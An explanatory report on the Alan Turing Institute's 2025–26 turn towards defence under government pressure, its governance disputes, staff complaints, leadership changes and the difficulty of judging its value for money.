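In July 2025, Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, asking that the institute "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", the BBC reported. He wanted defence and national security projects to "form a core" of its activities, with stronger ties to the security, defence and intelligence communities, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025). Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that the institute's non-defence activity "would need to be reoriented" to support this focus and strengthen Britain's sovereign AI capabilities. He also asked for research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do, and for results that supported the government's missions.

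Kyle did not ask for closures in the passages of the letter that reporters quoted, though some accounts made his demand sound more sweeping. An August 2025 opinion piece in UnHerd, for example, described the letter as an instruction to "shutter the vast majority of its research programs". A weather-forecasting team could reorient itself by working for the armed forces as well as the Met Office, but a project on health inequality would have struggled to adapt.

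Kyle suggested that the institute overhaul its leadership to reflect its "renewed purpose". He wrote that it should keep the funding it needed to carry out its reforms, but that further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter. He added that the government might review the institute's longer-term funding in 2026.

According to Civil Society, he also wrote that the reforms "should lead to reduced dependency" on government funding from 2026–27. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter, because the main customers for British defence research are government departments and agencies. The institute could replace part of its core grant with defence contracts and still depend on the state for most of its income.

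### Why a minister's letter carried weight

*Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) reports that Kyle acknowledged the institute's independence. He could not appoint its chief executive or rewrite its strategy, because the trustees do both. The 2017 Act lets ministers direct UKRI on how it spends its money, within limits, so UnHerd overstated the restriction when it said that ministers cannot interfere in funding decisions once they have approved UKRI's strategy. The convention that ministers do not choose research projects also gave the institute little protection, because Kyle was writing about its overall priorities and, as far as the published extracts show, did not name any project.

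He did have influence over the institute's income, most of which came from the state. EPSRC would have had to act to stop the £100 million grant early, but the institute had no promise of core funding after March 2029, and its reserves would not have covered its costs for long. Trustees have to think about a charity's future, so they had good reason to go along with the government even if they would have preferred a different mission.

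In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), a department spokesperson said that the institute was independent but "heavily reliant on public funding", and that it was therefore fair for the government to have "some kind of input on its future".

According to Packer, employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding if the institute did not do more defence research. The published extracts are milder, but a warning about future funding can have much the same effect on people planning research several years ahead.

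Kyle moved to another department in September 2025, but the policy continued. Later that month the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that the institute had made progress but that "further steps are needed" to give it a more focused model, according to Parallel Parliament. An UnHerd article had described a real change of focus as unlikely, partly on the grounds that EPSRC would want to avoid appearing to give in to political pressure. Eight months after that article, UKRI's panel recommended the change. The panel may have had its own reasons, but the funder had clearly not blocked what ministers wanted.

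### The reply and the October 2025 programme

Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, published their reply to Kyle on 15 August 2025. Packer reported that they agreed to "step up" the institute's work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, calling this a "duty" at a time of national need. They had already set up a working group of senior officials and institute staff, which had identified its first areas of work and would meet regularly. They also promised closer relations with the defence and security communities at board and executive level.

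Innes and Gurr said that work on health and the environment would continue where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Gurr wrote that defence should not be the "sole focus", according to the BBC's *UK’s Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. They did not mention any change in the leadership. Only days later, whistleblowers among the staff called the response "performative" and said that nothing had changed.

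In late October, the institute set out a programme to fulfil its promise. A new defence mission would develop AI tools to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks. The institute also planned more research on AI security, protective sensing and the assessment of strategic threats, building on its existing centres for defence AI, cyber defence and emerging technology. For the defence mission, researchers are writing standard tests that mimic attacks on real control systems, so that engineers can judge whether an AI agent is good enough to help defend those systems.

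Health and the environment remained among the institute's missions. The health mission was to develop digital twins of patients' hearts for use in the National Health Service. The team had already built a largely automatic method for making them and had applied it to more than 55,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health research database. The environmental mission was to develop "sovereign capability" in forecasting. The institute was now describing its weather research in the language of Kyle's letter, which may be part of what he meant by reorienting the institute.

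Claridge (2025), in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, attributed the shift partly to the institute's need to secure its future funding. Gurr described the changes as "a clear step up" on defence, with the institute still tackling problems in health and the environment. Both descriptions are plausible. The institute had added a defence mission without formally demoting health or the environment.

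Ministers avoided promising that this balance would last. On 30 October a member of the House of Lords asked what they were doing to stop the new cyber-defence programme from affecting funding for the institute's other AI research. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd replied for the government in November that defence was one of three "grand challenges" in the institute's strategy and that the new mission fell within that framework. She gave no assurance about funding for the other two challenges.

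Blythe Crawford, the former air force commander advising the board on defence, was to work with a group of defence and security experts and report in November. The institute had already launched its programme by then, so the advice could influence only the programme's later development. The institute does not appear to have published the advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether Crawford supported keeping three themes or favoured something closer to the single mission that UKRI's panel recommended a few months later.

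Crawford appears on a UK Parliament witness list as a director at Tiberius Aerospace, a defence company. If Crawford held this post while advising the board, the institute would have had a conflict of interest to manage, because such a company could benefit from more public spending on military AI. People from industry can also bring useful knowledge of what the armed forces need.

### The case for a security mission

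Supporters of the change can argue that security research suits a national institute. In its 2023 strategy, the institute argued that it filled a gap for problems too large for a university and too long-term for a loose network of researchers. Security research fits that description well because it often needs secret data, cleared staff and secure premises, which few university departments have, and it may produce nothing that a company could sell. But the institute had made the same argument for all three of its themes, and a project using hospital data from across the country could also be too big for one university. The argument therefore supports doing defence research more strongly than it supports putting it above everything else.

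UnHerd argued more specifically that Britain should do its own research on autonomous drones, electronic warfare and sensors, so that it relies less on foreign laboratories and contractors. It also cited a parliamentary committee's finding that few of the Ministry of Defence's AI applications had got beyond small experiments, and suggested that a well-funded institute outside the ministry might do better. Such an institute could help with research, but the committee complained that the armed forces did not adopt the tools they had tried, and an outside institute cannot make them do so.

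The institute also had a record in this area. It launched an applied research centre for defence and security in 2019 with an initial £3.5 million, according to the University of Southampton's *Alan Turing Institute launches new defence and national security applied research centre* (2019). When UKRI announced the £100 million grant in 2024, it praised the institute's "long and successful record of collaboration" with defence and security agencies. UnHerd wrote that people who work in AI respect the defence team more than the rest of the institute. The best evidence is probably that customers kept paying for defence and security work, which had become one of the institute's largest sources of income.

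In July 2025 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, argued for change on nearly the opposite grounds, accusing the institute of spreading itself too thin and ignoring defence and national security (UKTN, 2025). The institute's defence income makes it hard to argue that it ignored defence. Innes had reached a similar conclusion about the institute spreading itself too thin, based on its first ten years, but having too many projects is a reason to run fewer of them, whatever their subject.

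The remaining argument for the change is national need. Kyle called stronger AI capabilities "critical" to national security. The government had committed to NATO's target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035, and a government defence review had called greater use of AI and autonomy an immediate priority for the armed forces. Louis Mosley, head of Palantir UK, told the BBC that Britain was in "an AI arms race" and should put all its resources into staying ahead. Palantir supplies data software to the British armed forces, so he had a commercial interest in military AI.

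Few critics denied the need, but they could reasonably ask whether the institute was the right body to meet it and whether the money was new. When the BBC asked whether the institute's funding would count towards the NATO target, Downing Street said only that the part of the target for wider security spending, up to 1.5% of national income, would include investments in society's resilience. If the institute's grant did count, the government could report higher security spending without giving the institute more money.

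### The case against it

Critics worried most that the institute would stop its other work. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs Parliament's all-party group on AI, told Times Higher Education that some defence work would be welcome, but that making defence "virtually the exclusive domain" of the institute would be "a perversion" of its original mission. An employee who had consulted colleagues said a single focus was "too narrow" because AI is useful for many national priorities and a national institute should work on that scale.

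The institute replied that it would continue high-impact work on health and the environment. This was a fair answer in 2025, because Kyle had asked for defence to be "a core" of the institute's activities and the institute had kept all three themes. The answer became less convincing once UKRI's panel asked for a "single purpose mission".

Clement-Jones also feared for the institute's independence. In 2023 the institute had promised government, industry and civil society "truly independent, impartial and trusted advice". He wanted it to advise on the ethics and regulation of AI, and thought it would find it very hard to return to that role after the change. He thought ministers were using defence as "cover" for a wider failure at the institute.

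The department answered that public funding entitled it to a say. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks ministers should have no influence at all, but it does not address the problem of trust. Readers may doubt the institute's advice on how the police or the intelligence agencies should use AI when those agencies are among its largest customers. UnHerd suggested there was less to lose, writing that the institute "often seemed to get lost in highly politicized ethics debates".

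The institute could also lose academic partners by taking on a defence mission. It had links with 38 universities in 2023 and planned an open network with few barriers to entry. It expected its partnerships to benefit the public through open publication, which is difficult when research is secret. Academics were already calling Kyle's letter an attack on their freedom, according to UnHerd.

Supporters can reply that security research has brought academics in. The institute set up its 2019 centre partly to give the security forces access to university expertise. But UnHerd noted that the defence team drew on people from outside universities, and seems to have seen this as an advantage. How many academics stay will probably depend on how much of the work they can publish. Refusing to change had risks too. UnHerd warned that the institute could lose defence specialists who had become disillusioned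 during the dispute.

Neither side has dealt properly with the overlap between the institute and other government bodies. The Ministry of Defence has its own research agency, Dstl, and the government has an AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Kyle and the institute both justified the institute's work by comparing it with what companies and individual universities could do. That comparison leaves out government laboratories, which already have secret data and security-cleared staff.

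Dstl funds the institute's defence AI centre, and the institute is a founding member of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between government, industry and universities. This cooperation can prevent duplication, but it also makes it harder to show what the institute adds that Dstl could not do itself or commission directly from a university.

### What happened to the health and environment work

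In September 2025, Gurr and other leaders reportedly told staff at a meeting that health and environment work might continue with money from outside government, but later said that the institute needed to focus on the government's priorities. According to Times Higher Education, they also allegedly claimed that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy. That area, which included much of the institute's work on ethics and public policy, already had a lesser place in the new programme than health and the environment, which had their own missions. The annual report describes it as a "developing" function that responds to demand.

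The Alan Turing Institute appears to have kept its environmental research. In an October 2026 job advertisement, it listed environmental forecasting and sustainability among its areas of work, alongside defence and national security, fundamental research and "strategic capabilities". *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that George Williamson, the new chief executive, called "national resilience" the institute's main focus that month. Forecasting fits easily under that heading. It is more surprising that the institute kept sustainability, because much of that mission was about cutting emissions.

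The advertisement does not mention health, which had been one of three named themes since 2023. Its absence from the list of main research areas suggests that it has lost that status, though an advertisement for a language-modelling post is a poor guide to a whole research programme. The institute does not seem to have announced the closure of its work on digital hearts, which may be continuing under another heading or with outside money. Health projects with private or charitable backers, such as the work with Roche, probably have the best chance of continuing, since Innes and Gurr had told Kyle that these funders' interests would count.

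## Who controls the institute, and the complaints about how it was run

Peter Kyle could ask for a new mission, but only the institute's trustees could adopt one. Until February 2024, the institute's rules allowed a single board member to block such a change. By the time Kyle wrote in July 2025, 93 employees had declared that they had no confidence in the institute's executives.

### The founders' veto

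The founding universities and EPSRC shared control of the institute under a joint venture agreement. According to the 2023 panel's report for EPSRC, the agreement drew the board into operational decisions and gave every board member a veto.

This was a reasonable way to start. Each university was putting in its own money, and partners in a joint venture often want a veto over how their money is spent. The funder presumably had a veto too, since Neil Viner of EPSRC was on the board when the panel interviewed him in 2023.

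If the chief executive wanted to close a programme led by academics from one founding university, that university's board member could veto the closure, or agree to it only in return for something else. Executives who expected a veto might never have proposed the closure. Because a veto can only block changes, existing projects tend to survive under such rules, whatever their merits.

The panel found that the veto had sometimes made change "slow and difficult", though it gave no examples of blocked decisions. It also saw a risk that the board gave the founding universities' views too much weight relative to everyone else's. Some outsiders thought the institute was not inclusive, a problem the panel found most acute among academics. The panel considered the arrangement "hard to justify" once the universities had stopped contributing to core funding. Their earlier contributions had been tied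 to the government's first investment, not to later grants.

UKRI's governance auditors, working alongside the panel, noted that the institute would have to negotiate with its founding members to update its constitution. The founding members therefore had to agree to a change that would reduce their own power.

The auditors also thought EPSRC could ease "some tensions" with the institute by setting out its reporting requirements in a more structured way. They saw a case for an internal auditor, which the institute had decided not to appoint. An internal auditor would have given the trustees another check on the executives, which might have helped when staff began to complain.

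### The new constitution and the board

The February 2024 constitution required at least as many independent trustees as trustees nominated by the members. It probably also ended the individual veto. The panel had insisted that no board member should have one, and Jean Innes, then chief executive, wrote that the changes met the panel's requirements, though she did not mention the veto.

The universities kept a good deal of influence. In December 2024 the board still had one trustee nominated by each founding member, alongside independent trustees, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Jane Hillston appointed to the Turing's Board of Trustees* (2024). The universities also remain five of the company's six members. Company law normally lets members remove a director by a simple majority and change the constitution by a three-quarters majority. If each member has one vote, the five universities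 could do both against EPSRC's wishes, unless the institute's own rules prevent it. Trying to do so would put the institute's main grant at considerable risk.

Nine trustees appeared on the official register around the end of 2025, in the Charity Commission's *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*:

| Trustee | Appointed | Founding university |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Kelly | September 2017 | Cambridge |
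| Kerry Kirwan | April 2020 | Warwick |
| Vanessa Lawrence | August 2020 | – |
| Carina Namih | August 2020 | – |
| Hitesh Thakrar | August 2020 | – |
| Doug Gurr (chair) | July 2022 | – |
| Geraint Rees | October 2023 | University College London |
| Jane Hillston | November 2024 | Edinburgh |
| Anne Trefethen | November 2024 | Oxford |

If all five academics sat as their universities' nominees, they outnumbered the four independent trustees, which the new constitution was supposed to prevent. This apparent majority may only mean that the trustees, who update the register themselves, were slow to add someone, or that the constitution allows for vacancies. Gurr's departure in April 2026 would have widened the gap to five against three.

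The institute then advertised for at least two more independent trustees, with a closing date in June 2026, and advertised for two again in September. It is not clear whether the first round had failed or the board wanted more people. In September the institute particularly sought experience in leading human resources or in defence, security and national resilience. The posts are unpaid and take about 20 days a year.

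The institute had been considering more defence expertise on its board since at least September 2025, according to Research Live's *Alan Turing Institute CEO to depart*. Recruiting a former general would not necessarily satisfy UKRI, which wanted "key stakeholders" represented on the board. A retired officer knows what the armed forces need but does not represent the Ministry of Defence. The advertisement also made the board responsible for "aligning the Institute's renewed direction with government and funders". Trustees can properly do that, provided they have decided that the direction is good for the charity.

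### The scientific advisers who went missing

UKRI's panel also wanted external scientific advice reinstated. The trustees had stood down the institute's Scientific Advisory Board in 2021–22 and never brought it back.

The institute still received some advice after that. The 2023 panel interviewed members of three smaller advisory groups, which covered science and innovation, skills and people, and engagement with the wider field. In July 2023 Patrick Vallance, who had helped to choose Innes as chief executive, mentioned the institute's "scientific advisory groups" in the University of Edinburgh's *Partner News* (2023). The panel did not describe the groups' work, so it is hard to tell how closely they examined the research. Another advisory committee ended in February 2024, so the institute seems to have lost its outside scrutiny in stages over two or three years.

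EPSRC has good reason to want independent scientific review back. When a research council funds a single project, outside scientists normally review the proposal first. With a core grant, the institute receives a lump sum and chooses the projects itself. EPSRC's officials can check that the money was spent on research, but they are less able to judge whether a sea-ice model is better than its rivals. The trustees have much the same difficulty. Several are distinguished scientists, but none can be an expert in everything from heart disease to cyber defence, and the executives who brief them have an interest in defending their own programmes.

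Outside scientists could also tell the board when a project duplicates university work, which was one of the complaints the 2023 panel heard. A scientific board could also have told the trustees how much good research they were giving up when the institute decided to end 78 projects that did not fit its strategy.

The 2023 panel had a related worry that no single part of the institute checked the quality of the advice and technology it put its name to. The panel recommended a process for checking quality, with clear labels showing how ready each piece of software was for use.

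A new advisory board would have its own weaknesses. Many suitable experts work in universities that compete with the institute for grants. The trustees could also ignore the board's advice, though a written warning from outside experts would at least be harder to ignore.

### The staff letters of 2024

In early 2024 about 180 staff signed a letter expressing serious concerns about the institute's approach to diversity and inclusion. The institute had just appointed four men to senior scientific posts created to deliver the new strategy. If all the signatories were employees, they made up about two-fifths of the workforce.

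Four appointments are too few to prove bias, since a fair process could also have chosen four men. But the 2023 panel had also raised the issue. It praised the institute's work on diversity and the mix of people across its programmes, but found less diversity among senior leaders and heads of programmes and recommended finding ways to improve this. Innes's published reply to the panel, of March 2024, did not mention diversity.

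In December 2024, two months after the institute had begun consulting on redundancies, 93 employees told the board in a second letter that they had no confidence in the executive leadership, and asked the trustees to intervene. They again raised gender diversity, along with the job cuts and the institute's lack of direction. They also accused the executives of making poor decisions without enough accountability or transparency, and described a catastrophic decline in trust and rising stress and burnout. Civil Society cited a report that staff had also warned of damage to the institute's reputation from cost cuts.

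About a fifth of the staff signed the letter. People at risk of losing their jobs have a reason to distrust the managers making the cuts, but others may have agreed with the letter and been afraid to sign it. An internal review reportedly came to similar conclusions. If so, that is stronger evidence than the number of signatures, because the institute carried out the review itself.

The 2023 panel wanted the institute to produce a staff plan by March 2024, covering the skills it needed, career paths and support. The panel also doubted that staff understood the new strategy. Both points suggest that some of the trouble began before the redundancies, though neither shows that the executives managed people badly.

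The trustees could leave daily management to the executives, but they remained responsible for overseeing it. Once 93 employees had sent the letter directly to them, they could no longer say they did not know about the complaints.

### The complaint to the Charity Commission

By August 2025 staff had complained to UKRI and then made a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to an official regulator such as the Commission.

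The complaint concerned the institute's governance and internal culture. Staff linked these problems to the government's call for more defence research, according to Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers*. The BBC reported at the time that some feared the institute might collapse. Staff believed Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding, which makes that fear easier to understand.

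Innes and Gurr assured staff of their commitment to "honesty, integrity and transparency". The whistleblowers dismissed this assurance as performative. In public, the institute said it was making "substantial organisational change" to fulfil its role as the national institute. That statement explained why staff might be unhappy but did not answer the complaint about governance.

Gurr gave a more direct answer in a BBC interview published on 28 October 2025, saying that a third party had independently investigated the allegations and found no substance in them. He did not name the investigator. The investigation may have been thorough, but outsiders could not check who had carried it out, what the investigator had asked or whether the whistleblowers had given evidence. Gurr was also not neutral, since he chaired the board responsible for the governance that staff were complaining about.

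His account also conflicts somewhat with the reported findings of the earlier internal review. Both could still be right, because an investigator can find no breach of the rules even where staff are miserable, and the 2025 whistleblowers may have made different allegations from the 2024 letter-writers.

### What trustees must do, and what the regulator can do

Trustees must use a charity's money and powers only for its purposes, follow its constitution and the law, and act in its best interests. They must manage its resources responsibly and with reasonable care and skill, and be able to account for their actions. The institute's trustees are also company directors, with similar duties under company law.

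Trustees have wide discretion in law. They may choose a strategy that most of the staff dislike, or make people redundant, as long as they consider the relevant facts, manage any conflicts of interest and make a decision that reasonable trustees could make. The Commission does not normally replace their judgement with its own, and it leaves most employment disputes to tribunals. Much of what angered the institute's staff was therefore outside its remit.

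When the complaint became public, the Commission was still assessing it "to determine any regulatory role for us", Charity Times reported. By early September it had opened a regulatory compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). In such a case, the Commission questions the trustees and reviews documents to see whether they are meeting their duties. It opens a case when it has found something worth examining, which does not mean that anyone has done wrong.

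Such a case can end with no action, informal guidance, or formal advice on what the trustees need to do. The Charity Commission can also issue an official warning, which it may publish. For the most serious concerns, it can open a statutory inquiry, which allows it to freeze a charity's bank accounts, suspend or remove trustees, and appoint an interim manager to run the charity. It can also disqualify people from serving as trustees of any charity. It recently banned the trustees of a children's charity for 13 years after an inquiry.

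In March 2026 the Commission gave the institute's trustees formal regulatory advice and guidance and closed the case without opening a statutory inquiry. It does not appear to have published the advice, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the complaint it addressed or what it asked the trustees to change.

The institute can fairly say that the Commission looked into the matter for about six months and did not think it needed its strongest powers. The Commission would probably have gone further if it had found good evidence of serious misconduct or an immediate danger to the charity's money. The whistleblowers can reply that the Commission would have had little reason to give formal advice if it had no concerns at all.

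The Commission closed the case without clearing the institute of every allegation, and the advice did not prove any of them. The Commission may have thought that the trustees had made mistakes they could correct or were already correcting. It may also have considered some of the complaints outside its remit.

The decision also limited what the public could learn, because the Commission normally publishes a report with its findings and reasons after a statutory inquiry, but far less about compliance cases. If trustees ignore formal advice and the same problems come back, the Commission can treat that as evidence of mismanagement.

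### The departures of Innes and Gurr

Innes announced on 4 September 2025 that she would step down. She had led the institute since 2023 and planned to stay until its transformation programme finished later in the year. In Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025), she gave the completion of that work as her reason, saying "now is the right time for new leadership". Gurr thanked her for a "major contribution" and credited her with focusing the institute's priorities.

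By then staff had declared no confidence in the executives, and Kyle had suggested changing the leadership. Neither Innes nor Gurr cited these pressures in their statements. The pressures may have contributed to Innes's departure, but the order of events does not prove that they did, and a chief executive who has finished a difficult restructuring may well want to leave anyway.

One employee told Times Higher Education that her resignation "alone won't fix the Turing", because some board members and executives had been there for years before her. The employee wanted the leadership "fully refreshed". According to the register, six of the nine trustees had joined before 2023. But long service does not make someone a bad trustee, and replacing the whole board during a restructuring would have left no trustee who remembered why the institute had made its earlier decisions.

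Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, became interim chief executive. George Williamson was due to take over in May 2026. On 1 April, the day before UKRI published its review, the institute announced Gurr's resignation. It said he was leaving because he had been appointed chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, the government's competition regulator, where he had been interim chair since January 2025. The announcement did not link his departure to the review, the staff complaints or the Charity Commission's advice.

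Vanessa Lawrence, a trustee since 2020 and a former head of the mapping agency Ordnance Survey, took over as interim chair. In July 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a permanent chair to serve three years, with the option of three more. It wanted someone with experience of overseeing an organisation through major change and the standing to deal with the most senior people in government, research and defence. Candidates also had to hold security clearance or be willing to obtain it, which fits the institute's new mission.

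The new chair, unlike the other trustees, will receive a fee for about 30 days' work a year. Trustees normally serve unpaid, so a charity needs legal authority to pay one. The institute had not settled the amount when it advertised the post. It does not appear to have announced an appointment by early December 2026.

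## How value for money is judged, and the evidence on the institute

UKRI's reviewers judged the institute's value for money "not yet satisfactory" in April 2026, but UKRI did not publish the test they used. British public bodies have a fairly standard way of judging value for money, which works well for buying trains or building schools but much less well for research. As a result, people who disagree about the institute often disagree about what to count.

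### Economy, efficiency and effectiveness

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, defines good value for money as the optimal use of resources to achieve the intended outcomes. It breaks this down into economy, efficiency and effectiveness. Economy means keeping down the cost of what an organisation uses, such as staff, rent and computers. Efficiency is how much the organisation produces with those resources. Effectiveness is how far the spending achieves the intended outcomes.

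Economy at the institute depends mostly on pay and staff numbers, because staff cost £31.5 million in 2024–25, or 54% of all spending. Efficiency would cover outputs such as the software released or the doctoral students trained for each pound spent. To judge effectiveness, a reviewer would ask whether heart patients get better treatment because of the institute's digital hearts. In its 2024–25 annual report, the institute gives the trustees' competitive tender for a new auditor as an example of their attention to value for money. The tender is a fair example of economy, but it has little to do with what the public gets from the research.

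An organisation can keep to its budget and still waste money. The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) reports that UKRI had spent £46 million of a £49 million budget upgrading an aircraft when it decided to take the aircraft out of service.

The Treasury's guide to evaluation, the Magenta Book, asks evaluators to look at how officials carried out a policy, what difference it made and whether the benefits justified the cost. Only benefits that the spending caused should count, so evaluators must work out what difference the policy made before they can judge whether it justified the cost. The guide also advises planning an evaluation before the spending starts, so that evaluators have earlier figures to compare with. EPSRC and the institute probably missed that chance with the current grant, since UKRI's panel was still asking for a value for money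 framework two years into it.

### Why research fits these tests badly

The benefits of research often come late, so a reviewer midway through a grant sees most of the costs and few of the benefits. In 2023 the review panel praised Project Bluebird, the air traffic project with NATS and the University of Exeter, for delivering an AI system capable of controlling a section of airspace in live trials. Two years later the institute still described those trials as an ambition. The project may still be going well, because air traffic control systems should be developed cautiously.

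Credit for results is also hard to divide. Many of the institute's researchers also hold university posts, and their projects often have several funders. If each funder claims full credit for a result, the same benefit is counted more than once.

The hardest problem is that there is no clear alternative to compare the institute with. Britain has one national institute for data science and AI, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The 2023 panel's terms of reference allowed it to compare the institute with others, but its report does not compare costs.

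The National Audit Office found that decision-makers did not mainly use ratios of benefits to costs to choose between research facilities, because the benefits of any one proposal are so hard to value in money. It also found that UKRI had not issued specific guidance on monitoring how facilities perform, so its research councils did this in different ways. The auditors were looking at supercomputers, ships and laboratories, and the value of an institute whose main asset is its staff is probably even harder to measure.

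Evaluators can still collect evidence on research case by case. The same auditors looked at six publicly funded research facilities and found that all had already produced tangible benefits. One of them, UK Biobank, had helped develop ways to identify people at high risk of particular diseases.

### Additionality and leverage

Additionality is the benefit that would not have happened without the spending. If a professor spends two days a week at the institute and writes a paper that she would have written at her university anyway, the paper is not an additional benefit, however good it is. If the institute gave her access to security data that her university could not have obtained, most of the benefit is additional. Evaluators should also subtract whatever the institute displaces, such as similar work in Leeds that would have been funded if the institute had not won the grant.

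Funders like leverage, the outside money that core funding helps to attract, partly because it is much easier to calculate than additionality. The 2023 panel expected core funding to bring in much more money for research. It also warned that too small a core grant could be poor value, because the institute would struggle to attract partners.

The institute's figures for 2024–25 vary widely with the definition used. Its accounts show income of £49.0 million, including a core grant of £17.8 million. The other £31.2 million equals £1.75 for every pound of core funding, but much of it was also public money. The Charity Commission's register shows £37.1 million from government grants and contracts, including the core grant, which leaves £11.9 million from other sources.

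| What counts as outside income, 2024–25 | £ million | For each £1 of core funding |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the core grant | 31.2 | £1.75 |
| The same, without other UKRI money | 26.3 | £1.48 |
| Only income from outside government | 11.9 | £0.67 |

Even the 67p figure is slightly high, because it includes about £1 million of investment income, some of which the institute earned on grant money that funders had paid in advance. Without that income, the figure is 61p.

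On the £10 million core grant for 2021–22, the same calculations give about £4.11 from all other sources and £1.34 from outside government for each pound of core grant. Most of the drop in the second ratio between those two years came from the increase in the core grant, as non-government income fell only from £13.4 million to £11.9 million. A funder can therefore make an institute look worse at attracting money by increasing its grant. The fall in non-government income is a better reason for concern, particularly as that income was £15.5 million in 2020–21.

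These ratios don't show whether the core grant caused the other income. Roche, for example, might have paid a university for much the same work. Also, not all the money funds extra research of the institute's own choosing. The subsidiary that handles defence and security work took in £14.4 million in 2024–25 and spent £14.1 million, so its income mostly went on the work its customers had paid for, leaving little for other research.

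A reasonable argument for counting government contracts is that a defence agency can take its business elsewhere, so its willingness to come back is some evidence that the work is useful. But taxpayers fund both the institute and these contracts. If the institute wins more defence contracts under its new mission, the ratio that includes them will rise, while the ratio that excludes public money may not change.

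### Could anyone trace the core funding?

The 2023 panel could not trace the institute's core funding, so it also found it hard to see where the main benefits had come from. This is a serious gap for a judgement on value for money, which depends on comparing costs with results.

UKRI's funding auditors had the same difficulty and gave the institute only "limited assurance", according to the panel's report for EPSRC. The missing timesheets mattered most for employees who divided their time between projects. The auditors could not place significant reliance on the staff costs that the institute had charged to UKRI for these employees.

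The other accounting problems also made efficiency hard to measure. With a flat rate for overheads, a project that needed a lot of office space or administrative help could look cheaper than it was. Core spending was recorded only when it was paid, so the cost of one year's work could be counted in the next.

The auditors' summary reports no missing or misused money, and the findings on governance were more favourable. The auditors briefly reviewed how the institute managed EPSRC-funded grants. They thought its process for large programmes appeared to follow good practice, with staff tracking the finances and reporting to programme boards. They also noted that the institute's external auditors had approved its 2022–23 accounts without reservation. They expected standard measures of impact to help the institute demonstrate its results in future, which suggests that it did not yet have a full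 set.

The institute has since spent £1.9 million on a new system for managing its finances and resources, which it began using in April 2025. Such a system can bring together data on staff time and project costs, so it may fix some of the problems the auditors found.

New software is unlikely to settle the disagreement about what the money is for. The panel had wanted most of the money to support research, but the 2024–25 accounts describe the £17.8 million as covering "core operating costs". Some of those costs support research, but a reader cannot calculate how much research the core grant paid for.

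### Results, and who can take credit for them

The panel gave two main examples of work that added to what universities were doing. One was the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which the institute launched in 2022 to bring policymakers together with researchers from several disciplines. It has published research on intelligence gathered from public sources and on disinformation in the Russia-Ukraine war. A single university could write such reports but would have more trouble getting intelligence officials to help shape them.

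The panel's other example was a Covid-19 data laboratory that the institute set up with the Royal Statistical Society. It brought together experts from across the country to develop statistical and machine-learning methods for questions relevant to government policy. The panel thought both programmes had clearly made an impact, but published no figures for either.

Project Bluebird was listed separately, as work that connected advanced AI with practical uses. The institute plausibly adds something here too, since an air traffic company needs a partner that will stay with a project for years, though Exeter and NATS would share the credit.

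The weather system Aardvark is one of the better-measured recent results. Forecasters normally collect observations, use them to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, run a large physical simulation and then adjust the output for local use. Aardvark replaces all these steps with one AI model. According to the Alan Turing Institute, it can forecast up to ten days ahead and is about as accurate worldwide as the US weather service's Global Forecast System, using only about 10% of the available data. It produces a forecast in minutes on a desktop computer. The American system is not the most accurate, but matching it with so little data and computing power is impressive, and could especially help countries that cannot afford a supercomputer.

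Most of the credit probably belongs to the University of Cambridge. The institute describes its role as "supporting" researchers there. Richard Turner, who leads the institute's research on AI weather prediction, is also a Cambridge professor. The institute can fairly claim a share of the credit, but there is no obvious way to decide whether that share should be a tenth or a third. The benefit to the public is still to come. In 2025 the team was working with meteorologists in Ghana and Senegal to put the system into use.

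Credit for a smaller project is easier to assign. In spring 2025 the government commissioned a team at the institute to find out how small a language model could be and still reason well about a practical problem. In six weeks the team produced a model small enough to run on a laptop, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The institute reported that the model performed about as well as the best large models of the time at answering health questions from a person's symptoms and medical history. That was only one task, and the team appears to have started with a model that others had trained and released. But the institute's own staff did the work, and they published the code so that others could check it.

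Other figures show activity more than effect. By 2023 more than 400 people had contributed to the Turing Way, the institute's online guide to doing data science openly and ethically, and users had downloaded it over 17,000 times. The panel thought highly of the guide but could not tell how far its influence extended. The download count does not show how many people read the guide or changed how they work because of it.

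### The case for closing the institute

Tony Blair and William Hague made the best-known call to close the institute in June 2023. Times Higher Education reported that they also proposed a new national AI laboratory to make Britain less reliant on Google DeepMind. The fullest argument came two years later from the technology writer Alex Chalmers, in an essay that Muffett (2025) republished in *How not to build an AI Institute*. Chalmers did not quite demand closure, but argued that the institute had failed despite spending over £250 million. That sum is plausible, since the institute spent about £229 million in the five years to March 2025 alone.

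Chalmers traced the failure to how EPSRC had set up the institute. Academics kept their main jobs at their universities and often spent at most a couple of days a week at the institute. One former employee said that some treated it as "a fancy coffee room". As a result, the institute never developed a research culture or many capabilities of its own.

By Chalmers's count, the five founding universities paid in £5 million in 2019 and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer partners paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million. Chalmers called the founders' gain a profit, which is a bit unfair because universities have to spend grants on research. But the figures support the suspicion that public money was awarded partly on the basis of membership, not just merit.

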